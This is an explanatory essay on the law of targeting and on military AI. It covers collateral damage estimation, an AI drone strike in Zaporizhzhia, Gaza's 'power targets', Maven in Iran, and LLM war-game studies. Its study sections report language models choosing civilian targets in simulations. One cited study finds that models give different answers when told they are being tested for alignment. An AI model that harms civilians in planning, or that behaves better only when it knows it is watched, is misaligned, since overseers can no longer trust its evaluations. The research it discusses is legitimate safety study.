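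The 1954 Hague Convention forbids attacks on important cultural property, as well as military uses that would expose it to damage, but allows an exception when military necessity "imperatively" requires one. The Convention does not define that necessity, but its 1999 Second Protocol allows an attack under this exception only if the site's function has made it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage. Normally an officer commanding at least a battalion must make the decision, and the attacker must give a warning if circumstances permit. For sites on a special list, the highest operational level of command must decide. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined the Second Protocol.

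The International Criminal Court tried Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi for such an attack. He belonged to an armed group that held Timbuktu, in Mali, in 2012, and he oversaw attacks on ten religious and historic buildings, most of them mausoleums. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced in September 2016 to nine years in prison. The group already controlled the city, as Islamic State did at Palmyra, but the judges held that destroying the buildings still counted as an attack. They considered crimes against property generally less grave than crimes against people, but in judging the gravity of this one they took into account what the buildings meant to the people of Timbuktu. People's affection for an object has no such weight in the law on military objectives.

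The Geneva Conventions are less strict. Blue Shield's *The Geneva Conventions 1949 and Additional Protocols 1977* cites a Red Cross commentary under which the destruction of property must be extensive to count as a grave breach, so an isolated incident would not qualify.

### How planners estimate collateral damage

Even when the target is lawful, Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The comparison depends on what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand. A strike may therefore be lawful even if it unexpectedly kills many people, or unlawful even if it kills nobody. The Protocol doesn't specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a given military advantage, such as destroying an ammunition store.

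Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to give a warning if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also call off a strike once they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

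Chatham House (2018) points out that these duties apply to hurried strikes in the middle of a battle as well as to strikes that planners have studied for weeks, although what is feasible differs greatly. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to address the presumption of civilian status and added a section on verifying targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023).

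Armed forces have turned part of this work into a routine called collateral damage estimation. American planners go through up to five levels. They confirm what the target is, check it against a list of protected sites and draw a zone around the aim point based on the weapon's accuracy and how far its blast and fragments reach. If a civilian building lies inside the zone, they consider a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another angle of attack. If they still can't avoid damaging the building, they estimate how many people are likely to be in it at the time of the attack and how many the weapon would kill or injure. The method does not account for a weapon malfunctioning or someone happening to walk past.

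A non-combatant casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian casualties above which an officer has to ask a superior to approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American strikes that planners expected to kill about 30 or more civilians needed the defence secretary's approval. The threshold determines who must approve a strike, not whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, so killing five people to destroy one truck may be unlawful even if the threshold is 30.

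Soldiers may still come to treat the number as an allowance. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that, early in the Gaza war, the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter whom Lavender marked. The army replied that its procedures require an individual assessment for each target. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) uses a simulated casualty value of this kind to score the targets that language models choose in war games.

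### Do later deaths count?

Collateral damage estimates have traditionally focused on the area around the explosion. In 1991 the American-led coalition's attacks on Iraq's electricity system cut its capacity to 15 percent of the pre-war level. By one estimate, about 70,000 civilians died as a result, after hospitals lost capacity and sewage went untreated. Lawyers call such later harm from the loss of a service "reverberating effects".

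In the Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (2025), Robert Kolb, a Geneva law professor who also advises the Swiss military command, reviews which harm lawyers count when judging whether collateral damage is excessive. For many years they counted only harm near the point of impact, but opinion has moved towards including later harm that a commander could reasonably foresee. Morais Figueiredo's *Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict* (2026) reports a growing consensus on this, but finds it unclear how most armed forces include such effects in their planning. The Red Cross also counts foreseeable later harm from cyber operations, which can disable a service without physically damaging anything.

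Kolb thinks a commander should consider how foreseeable and how probable the later harm is, whether civilians can repair or replace what they lose, and whether the total harm is excessive. Experience makes more harm foreseeable. Kolb thinks planners in 1991 may not have known what would happen when Iraq lost electricity, but their successors do. In 2014, Israeli shelling reportedly shut down Gaza's only power plant. The loss of electricity reduced water pumping and sewage treatment, and bakeries baked less bread.

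The duty covers only death, injury and damage to objects, so several hours without television do not count. Kolb also describes an exercise in which a commander expects light damage to a power station and a quick repair, but an exceptional shortage of spare parts prevents the repair. The commander could not reasonably have foreseen the shortage, so the additional harm does not make the attack unlawful. Kolb thinks the law also permits an attack when it is unclear whether the harm will be excessive, although many Western commanders would hold back for moral or political reasons.

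### One substation, judged twice

Suppose that a single electricity substation feeds a drone factory and a hospital. The factory makes 100 attack drones a day for the army and has no generators. A replacement transformer would take six weeks to arrive. The hospital has 40 patients who depend on powered equipment, and enough diesel for two days. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The substation is a military objective by use, because without it the army would lose about 4,200 drones over the six weeks. If the factory had a second power line, cutting the one from the substation might achieve nothing, and the attacker could no longer show a definite military advantage.

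The attacker plans to hit the transformer at three in the morning with a small warhead. The nearest home is well outside the blast, and there is a 10 percent chance of killing one technician. Damage to the substation does not count as civilian damage, because the substation is the military objective. If only the blast is counted, the attack is expected to kill 0.1 civilians, and hardly any lawyer would call that excessive.

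Now the planners include the hospital. They estimate a 30 percent chance that fuel deliveries will fail, in which case 20 patients would die before ambulances could move them. That adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 expected deaths, which makes the total about 60 times the original figure. Kolb considers a similar case, a power station that supplies an army and three hospitals whose patients nobody can move, and concludes that the commander has to take the patients into account.

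Reasonable commanders could disagree about whether six deaths are excessive, since 4,200 drones might kill a great many people. They could also disagree about how to calculate the expected deaths. A lawyer might argue that the patients will probably survive, so their deaths are possible but not "expected". Multiplying the probabilities seems the better method, because an army that carried out ten such strikes should expect about 60 patients to die and could hardly call those deaths unforeseeable.

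Article 57 may prohibit the attack in any case. If a separate cable runs from the substation to the factory, and cutting it would stop production for nearly as long, the attacker has to cut the cable instead. The planners can do this only if they know the cable exists, so the patients' legal protection depends partly on whether someone has checked a diagram of the local grid.

Whether a strike is proportionate also depends on other attacks. The expected deaths fall almost to zero if the hospital can switch to another substation, but rise again if a different unit destroyed that substation last night. If ten planners each approve a strike on a different substation and assume the other nine will keep working, they could together black out a city, even though each strike looked proportionate when its planner approved it.

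### What a machine cannot tell from a picture

Programmers can write some of these rules into a weapon fairly easily. Software can store the coordinates of protected sites, calculate a blast zone and block attacks that would exceed a casualty limit. It can learn to recognise the blue-and-white shield that marks cultural property, or the three orange circles that may mark a dam or nuclear power station. But a dam without the circles is still protected, so software that treats every unmarked dam as a lawful target would not comply with the law. Devitt (2022) warns that if engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on protected objects, the system will not prioritise finding and protecting those objects.

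It is much harder to write a rule for deciding how an object is used than for recognizing what it is. A tank's appearance is good evidence that it is a military objective, because a tank qualifies by nature. A substation looks the same whether it powers a drone factory or a bakery. Evidence of its military use is more likely to come from intercepted orders or delivery records than from a drone's camera.

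Whether an attack offers a definite advantage depends on the commander's plan and on what has happened since morning. To define "excessive", a programmer could set an exchange rate, such as one civilian death for every 700 drones, and the software would apply it consistently. The substation strike would narrowly fail that test, because 4,200 drones would justify six deaths and the planners expect 6.1. But someone would have to choose the rate, and the Protocol gives no reason to prefer 700 to 70 or 7,000. A sensible rate would also change as the war developed.

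Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that commanders can make all these judgments before launch. In a version of this argument that Devitt cites, commanders must understand the weapon's limits and restrict where and for how long it operates, and may also have to add human supervision where there are many civilians. The reply works well for a strike on one known substation an hour away, because a commander has already judged that target and the drone only has to find it, much as a cruise missile would.

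The law is harder to comply with when a commander approves a category of targets, such as any substation in a district for the next week, because it requires a decision about each object in the circumstances at the time of attack. A commander who has studied every substation in the district might still comply, provided nothing changes. But over a week, a factory that a substation supplies may close, or a hospital may lose its other power line. Article 57 requires the attacker to call off the strike if such a change makes the target civilian or the harm excessive, but a drone without a radio link can't receive that information. Shorter missions and smaller areas reduce this risk, but governments disagree about whether a treaty should require them.

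## How AI systems come to select valued assets

An AI system can direct an attack at a valued asset even if nobody has named that object. An operator may give a weapon a civilian category to look for, such as fuel tanks. Software that proposes targets may lengthen the list of objects an air force considers worth bombing. A language model that plans a campaign may pick a power station or a hospital without anyone suggesting it. The first two methods have reportedly been used in wars, while the public evidence on the third comes from experiments.

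### A drone that looked for propane tanks

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged Russian drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

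Ukrainian investigators think an operator chose this petrol station as the destination before launch and loaded images of the terrain into the drone. They think the drone could navigate by those images without a radio link, and that software on board searched for the exact point to hit as the drone approached. The software's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, which could make a small warhead's explosion much larger.

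The drone did not reach the tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there. According to Tu.no's Norwegian report, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), it crashed into a wall and its remains killed the three people. In both accounts, the victims died because the drone failed in the last seconds of its flight.

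If this reconstruction is right, a person decided to attack a petrol station and the software selected which part of it to hit. The person's decision matters more in explaining how a valued asset came to be attacked. A station that serves motorists is a civilian object, and better image recognition would only have made the attack on it more destructive. A pilot watching live video might have steered around the building, but might also have hit the tanks and killed more people.

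The operator's motive is unknown. One city petrol station matters little to an army's fuel supply, so Russia may have wanted to frighten residents or to test the software on an easily recognised object.

### What the wreckage shows

According to Meduza, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones as they approached, but weaker evidence that software chose the final target, because a drone that follows stored images to a fixed point doesn't need an antenna either.

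The computer inside is limited as evidence in the same way, because it can run software that chooses targets or software that only navigates. Investigators recovered Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which are small computers used in robots that cost a few hundred dollars. Reporters from The New York Times photographed two of the modules, and Nvidia confirmed what they were from the pictures.

The claim that AI selected the target therefore depends mostly on the drone's code. Ukrainian officials say the module in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. They say experts who read its contents found the categories of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. Nobody outside the Ukrainian investigation has publicly confirmed this. The two modules that reporters photographed came from other drones, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people.

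The officials' account is still more likely than not. The hardware is real, Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July, and recognising a propane tank is not hard for a computer of this kind. But independent experts would have to examine the code to settle whether this drone picked its own target or followed a route to one a person had marked.

### "Power targets" in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army has used AI much earlier in the process, to decide what goes on the target list. Lavender marks people, and another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. That is about 730 times the old rate, although a day of war is not a fair comparison with an ordinary year.

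+972 Magazine reported in November 2023, based on interviews with current and former intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had a category of "power targets". These included universities, banks, government offices and high-rise blocks in city centres. Three sources who had worked on such strikes said their purpose was to put "civil pressure" on Hamas, the group that governed Gaza. According to army figures cited by the magazine, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets.

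If the sources are right about the purpose, this was coercion by punishment, which the law does not accept as a military advantage. The army replied that it attacks military targets, not civilians, and that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among the population. It also denies that software selects its targets and says, as it did about Lavender, that analysts must assess each one.

Officers, not the Gospel, created the category of power targets, and the army had bombed high-rise buildings in earlier rounds of fighting. The published accounts do not show how many of the 1,329 targets the software proposed.

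But such software could lengthen a list of this kind. A former intelligence official told the magazine that almost every building in Gaza had some connection to Hamas, so an officer who wanted to justify bombing a tower could find one. Software that searches large amounts of intelligence can find these connections far faster than an analyst can, and a single office that Hamas uses may be enough to make a whole tower a target.

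The number of analysts also used to limit the length of the target list. One officer compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. An army that measures its analysts this way will tend to get more targets of lower value, and a faster tool makes this worse.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven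 a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding.

O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets beforehand and several teams can work at once, so this rate doesn't show how long each target was reviewed. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks that operators have very little time to check that each target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow.

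After a month, the strikes had hit 13,000 targets. By July the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". Iran was still fighting in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for progress towards winning.

An air force that has already hit its best targets can stop, hit the same places again, or lower its standard for what counts as a target. Lowering the standard is the option that endangers valued assets, and it happened long before AI. American bombers had destroyed most of North Korea's cities and industry by 1953, and that May they attacked irrigation dams.

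In Iran, the shortage of targets came at roughly the time American strikes were hitting bridges, railways and energy sites. Trump's threats against bridges and power plants explain the choice of those targets at least as well as the shortage does. No public evidence establishes that Maven proposed those sites, or that it had stopped finding others.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. The Pentagon has not published its findings, but several news organisations have cited officials who confirm that the United States was responsible.

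The attackers apparently did not mean to hit a school. Outdated American intelligence listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Minab strike therefore differs from the three ways of losing a bridge, because the attackers hit the building they aimed at but mistook it for a military site.

Accounts differ on how much AI is to blame for this. According to the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, human reviewers worked from old information and had little reason to doubt it. Newer satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had been added to the site, but it is unclear whether anyone asked to compare them with older ones. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and had several layers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed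 a note identifying the site as a school.

Other reports place more of the blame on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg report that cites officials involved in the unreleased review. Bloomberg lists four causes, including outdated imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline goes further than these findings because it names only AI.

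Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these accounts. AI carried the faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it, though it did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. This seems the best reading of the public evidence. In a slower campaign, an analyst might have looked at the site again before anyone acted on the wrong database entry. It is impossible to know whether an analyst would have looked, or would have noticed the new walls.

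### A planning model with a menu of strikes

In Zaporizhzhia, Gaza and Iran, people still decided what kinds of object to attack. Drinkall's October 2025 experiment, adapted from an earlier simulation of crisis escalation, tested what happens when language models make that decision.

Each run of the simulation has six fictional countries, all played by the same language model. One of them, Oceana, has just launched a surprise air and sea attack on its neighbour Eastland. The others include a distant ally and a mediator. In each of 14 turns, every country picks up to three actions from a menu of 30, and a separate prompt summarises the consequences before the next turn. Drinkall ran the simulation 90 times, 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. A third of the runs were set in the South China Sea, a third in Eastern Europe and a third in the Middle East.

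Half of the options on the menu are strikes. Five are on military targets, such as an airbase. Five are on dual-use targets: a bridge, a telecom hub, a power facility, a port and a railway station. The other five are on civilian targets: a refugee camp, a school, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential area.

Drinkall measures the choices in three main ways:

- **Civilian target rate** is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per run. LLaMA-3.1's rate of 3.47 means about 104 such strikes in 30 runs.
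- **Dual-use target rate** is the same average for dual-use targets. A high rate does not mean that the strikes were unlawful, because the menu never says how much a particular power facility helps the enemy's forces.
- **Simulated casualty value** is a fixed number of expected civilian deaths for each type of dual-use or civilian target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. Drinkall averages it over the strikes a model selects, and separately records the worst strike in each run.

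| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models chose civilian targets in some runs, LLaMA-3.1 clearly more often than Gemini-2.5. GPT-4o was in between. Its average number of civilian strikes was not statistically distinguishable from either of the others, but it had fewer runs with any civilian strike than LLaMA-3.1. The region made little difference to civilian strikes but mattered somewhat more for dual-use strikes, with Gemini-2.5 choosing 1.8 times as many in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

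Across all models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each type of target has a fixed value, so the models must have moved towards deadlier types. The share of turns with at least one civilian strike rose from 2.5 percent early on to 25.3 percent at the end, and for LLaMA-3.1 it reached 47.3 percent.

Civilian strikes also came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 made about 27, all in five runs, and LLaMA-3.1 made 104 in 20 runs. Both models averaged about five civilian strikes in the runs that had any. Retaliation is a plausible reason, because each country sees what the others have done. Drinkall collected the models' stated reasons but has not analysed them.

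### How much of this comes from the menu

Drinkall accepts that including 15 strikes among the 30 available actions may have encouraged aggression, and did not test other lists. No competent military staff would give a commander a list of options that includes bombing a refugee camp. A model that must choose three actions a turn for 14 turns, in a war that has already started, may eventually try most of the actions listed.

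In each run, six countries can each take up to three actions in each of 14 turns, for a total of 252. If they took all 252 and chose at random, more than 40 would be civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 made fewer than four, so the models strongly avoided these strikes, though not reliably.

The menu also made civilian targets unusually easy to avoid. The hospital option, for example, states that the strike will end emergency care for the area. The experiment therefore measures whether a model will choose a civilian target when told what the strike will do, but not whether it would detect that a supposed naval base is now a school.

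The results for dual-use targets may matter more for this subject. All three models chose them between 5 and 16 times as often as civilian targets, with no significant difference between the models. Drinkall's casualty values also omit the reverberating effects of these strikes, which account for much of the damage. A power facility has a value of only 10, the average death toll of the three deadliest strikes on such sites in a conflict database. A model that spared the hospital and destroyed the grid would therefore score as fairly restrained.

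The individual values are also rough. One event with 471 recorded deaths accounts for most of the figure for hospitals, and one list in the paper has an airport where the catalogue shown to the models has a school. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it cannot establish whether officers given the same options would have done better or worse. It does support the narrower findings that models differ in how readily they choose civilian targets and that all three became less restrained as the simulated war went on.

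### Tests from 2026

The three models Drinkall tested are now obsolete. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones in January and February 2026, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had to write its own plan for each of 136 situations, rather than choose from a list of options. The situations come from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and many contain a legal trap, such as a cultural site, a dual-use object or a military target next to a protected building. AI judges graded the plans using checklists written by military lawyers.

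Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 percent of the cases where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. Three large open models scored between 75 and 83 percent. Three models small enough to fit on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 percent, and often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. Attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent of all violations, the second-largest share after disproportionate force.

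The small models became much worse when compressed to use less memory and run faster. Rounding Llama-3.2-3B's weights from 16 bits to 4 reduced its compliance from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. This matters if an army wants to run a planning model at the front without a connection to a data centre. The result has little bearing on drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia, because software can recognise propane tanks in a picture without a language model.

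Li and colleagues also found that the more often a model named the relevant legal constraint, the more often it complied. They conclude that most violations occur because models fail to notice a constraint rather than ignore it. That is a reasonable guess, but the correlation does not prove it, since a more capable model would probably be better at both naming constraints and complying with them.

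The scores are hard to interpret, partly because the three AI judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the nine models tested, so each helped to grade its own plans. The 8 percent failure rate also comes from deliberately difficult cases. The share of ordinary targets that would be unlawful could be far lower, or higher if the intelligence is worse than in the test.

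Refusals were also an unreliable safeguard. The commercial models refused every scenario from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable.

A model may also behave differently when told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 20.7, but it dropped to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models with it.

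Deciding to start a war is different from choosing targets in one, and neither Drinkall nor Li and colleagues used that sentence in their prompts. But if a few words can change a model's answers this much, good scores on a legal benchmark are weak evidence of how the model would plan a real campaign, where the prompt would be about winning.

### Would machines choose more carefully than people?

Some experts think weapons are safer without a human involved, while the Red Cross firmly opposes such weapons, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Since the 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that they are safer. He argues that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while there is doubt. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It can combine more sensors than a soldier can,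 record what it did and report abuses by the people around it. Arkin expects machines to do better than soldiers, though not to be perfect.

Human conduct in war is not a high standard. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Crootof (2026), a law professor, recalls two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. People made errors like the one at Minab without AI, and an argument against AI that cites Minab needs to account for this.

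The argument about emotions is strongest for a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. It is weaker for officers choosing buildings from a list, because they are seldom in danger, though revenge can still affect them. Speaking about the war in Gaza, an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Software may remove the anger from a decision to kill, but also some of the reluctance.

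The claim that AI improves recognition is the easiest to test with data. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven today, but they show that the military used it while it was still less accurate than its own analysts.

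Correctly recognising an object also does not establish that it is a military target. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that during the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. By the survivor's account, the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and without that detection the men would probably have driven past.

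Shabibi also looked at American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which in fact increased. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier in 2017, and the military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so it is unclear whether Maven caused the increase.

The Minab case supports the proponents more than it first appears to. Comparing old and new satellite images is tedious work that computers do well, and a program could have flagged the new walls and entrance. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope automatic checks against public maps will catch such errors. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. Lewis thinks having someone check the result afterwards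 matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

Record-keeping has had mixed results. The unencrypted module from Zaporizhzhia gave investigators more insight into an attack than they would usually get from a drone with a human pilot. But someone also has to be willing to publish what the records show, and nearly nine months after the Minab attack the Pentagon had not released its findings.

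Even if AI makes each strike more careful, the total harm also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose an air force without AI carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.5 civilians each, or 50 in all. With AI, it cuts the average to 0.1 but carries out 1,000 strikes, killing 100 civilians. More strikes might still save lives overall by ending a war sooner. That has not happened in Iran, but one war is not enough to reject the idea.

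Arkin's argument is about how to attack a target properly, and it could well be right about that. It offers less protection to power stations, banks and petrol stations when a government wants to hit them. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, a more accurate drone would have hit the propane tanks.

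## Whether a war between machines would spare people

Some people hope for more from military AI than careful targeting: a war in which machines fight only one another. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines replace soldiers on both sides.
2. The machines fight each other, away from civilians.
3. The side that loses its machines concedes.
4. The war therefore harms few people.

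The first premise is slowly coming true. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using ground robots and aerial drones but no infantry. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports that China and Russia aim to begin major automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030. For now, though, drones in Ukraine mostly attack soldiers, vehicles and buildings.

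The second premise is most plausible at sea or high in the air. Wars on land are usually about places where people live, and armies launch and repair their drones near towns and roads. But even if the first two premises were true, the argument would depend on the third.

### After the last drone

Two imaginary countries, Arvania and Belmora, both claim a border province. Neither has any soldiers. Their drones have been fighting over an empty desert, and this morning Arvania shot down Belmora's last one. Arvania has 500 left, and nobody has died.

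Belmora has lost only machinery. Its officials still run the province and its power stations still work. If Arvania's drones could only fight other drones, Belmora could ignore them and keep the province. It will concede only if it fears what the drones might do next, such as closing its port or burning its refineries. Schelling called this the power to hurt. Arvania could also try to take the province without Belmora's consent, but then its drones would have to drive out or kill the people who run it.

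A threat may be enough to end the war without bloodshed, but Belmora's people are safe only if their government gives in quickly. Pape's record of bombing campaigns suggests that governments often hold out while their civilians suffer.

The two countries could instead agree beforehand that whoever loses the drone battle gives up the province, but nobody could make either country accept the result. Herodotus describes a similar agreement between Sparta and Argos in the sixth century BC, which failed for the same reason. Each city chose 300 men to fight for a disputed district while the main armies went home. By nightfall two Argives and one Spartan were still alive. The Argives ran home to announce their victory, but the Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead, so Sparta claimed victory too. The full armies then fought, with heavy losses on both sides.

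Soldiers have surrendered to machines because the machines could kill them. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. By its account, one robot exploded at the soldiers' dugout, and they surrendered when a second approached.

### Why the factory becomes a target

Now suppose each country has a factory that makes 100 drones a day. After ten days Arvania will have 1,500 drones and Belmora 1,000. After thirty days they will have 3,500 and 3,000. Arvania controls the sky today, but within a month its lead in drones will shrink to about 17 percent.

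Arvania therefore has a strong reason to attack Belmora's factory while it is undefended. Shooting down 100 drones destroys one day's production, whereas closing the factory for six weeks stops Belmora from making 4,200. The factory makes weapons, so it is a military objective. Belmora could protect production by spreading it across hundreds of small workshops, as Ukraine has done with much of its drone industry. But that puts workshops among homes, and it encourages the attacker to look for something all the workshops need, such as electricity or imported chips.

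Armies bombed arms factories long before they had drones, but the means of making weapons matters more to an army of machines. Such an army mainly runs out of machines, while an army of soldiers can also run out of trained people, whom no country can replace quickly.

The war in Ukraine already includes such attacks. Ukrainian drones have repeatedly struck the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan, where Russia builds its long-range Geran drones. In April 2024 one hit a workers' hostel there and injured at least a dozen people. That October Ukraine struck a microchip plant in Bryansk. The strikes on the Wildberries warehouses are also examples, if Zelensky was right about the drone parts.

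Some of the people who design the machines may become targets too. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. If a country's defence depends on a few hundred engineers, an enemy will probably consider killing them.

If neither side can replace its losses before the war ends, both have less reason to attack factories. In a war that lasts a week, destroying a shipyard that needs a year to build an uncrewed submarine gains the attacker almost nothing. But many machines are quicker to replace. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a claim by the American manufacturer Kratos that it could build several hundred Valkyrie uncrewed jets a year.

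### Lost machines and lost crews

There is some evidence that governments react more calmly when they lose machines than when they lose people. In war games described in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave national security professionals a crisis in which an opponent shoots down one of their aircraft. The crisis was identical for all groups, except that some lost a drone and others lost an aircraft with people on board. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiment also supported this finding.

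Real crises suggest the same. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump called off a planned strike and said killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone, after well over a hundred attacks on American bases in the region. The United States responded by hitting more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

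These findings support the hopeful argument in the first days of a crisis, when losing a drone matters little to a country that has many more. They apply less to Belmora, which has lost all its drones and with them its defence, so its government has far more reason to do something desperate.

A battle between machines might also spare people by showing both sides who is stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countries sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win, and each has reason to exaggerate its strength. If a machine battle could settle that disagreement, the two sides might make a deal before many people died.

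Suppose the province is worth 100 points to each country. Arvania thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and expects the war to do it 10 points of damage, so it won't settle for less than 60. Belmora puts its own chance at 60 percent, expects the same damage and wants at least 50. Their demands add up to 110, so no division of the province satisfies both. After losing the drone battle, Belmora lowers its estimate to 30 percent and its demand to 20. Any deal that gives Arvania between 60 and 80 points is now better for both than continuing the war.

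This works only if Belmora believes it would lose again. It may blame its defeat on a software fault that it expects to fix overnight, or it may have hidden drones that Arvania doesn't know about. Machine forces can change faster than armies of soldiers, so one defeat may be weaker evidence of how the next battle would go.

### Cheaper wars may be more frequent

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would make wars more common. They assume, optimistically, that these weapons follow the rules of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. They worry that a government that risks few of its own people faces less opposition at home when it attacks. Even if each war killed fewer people, more wars could kill more in total.

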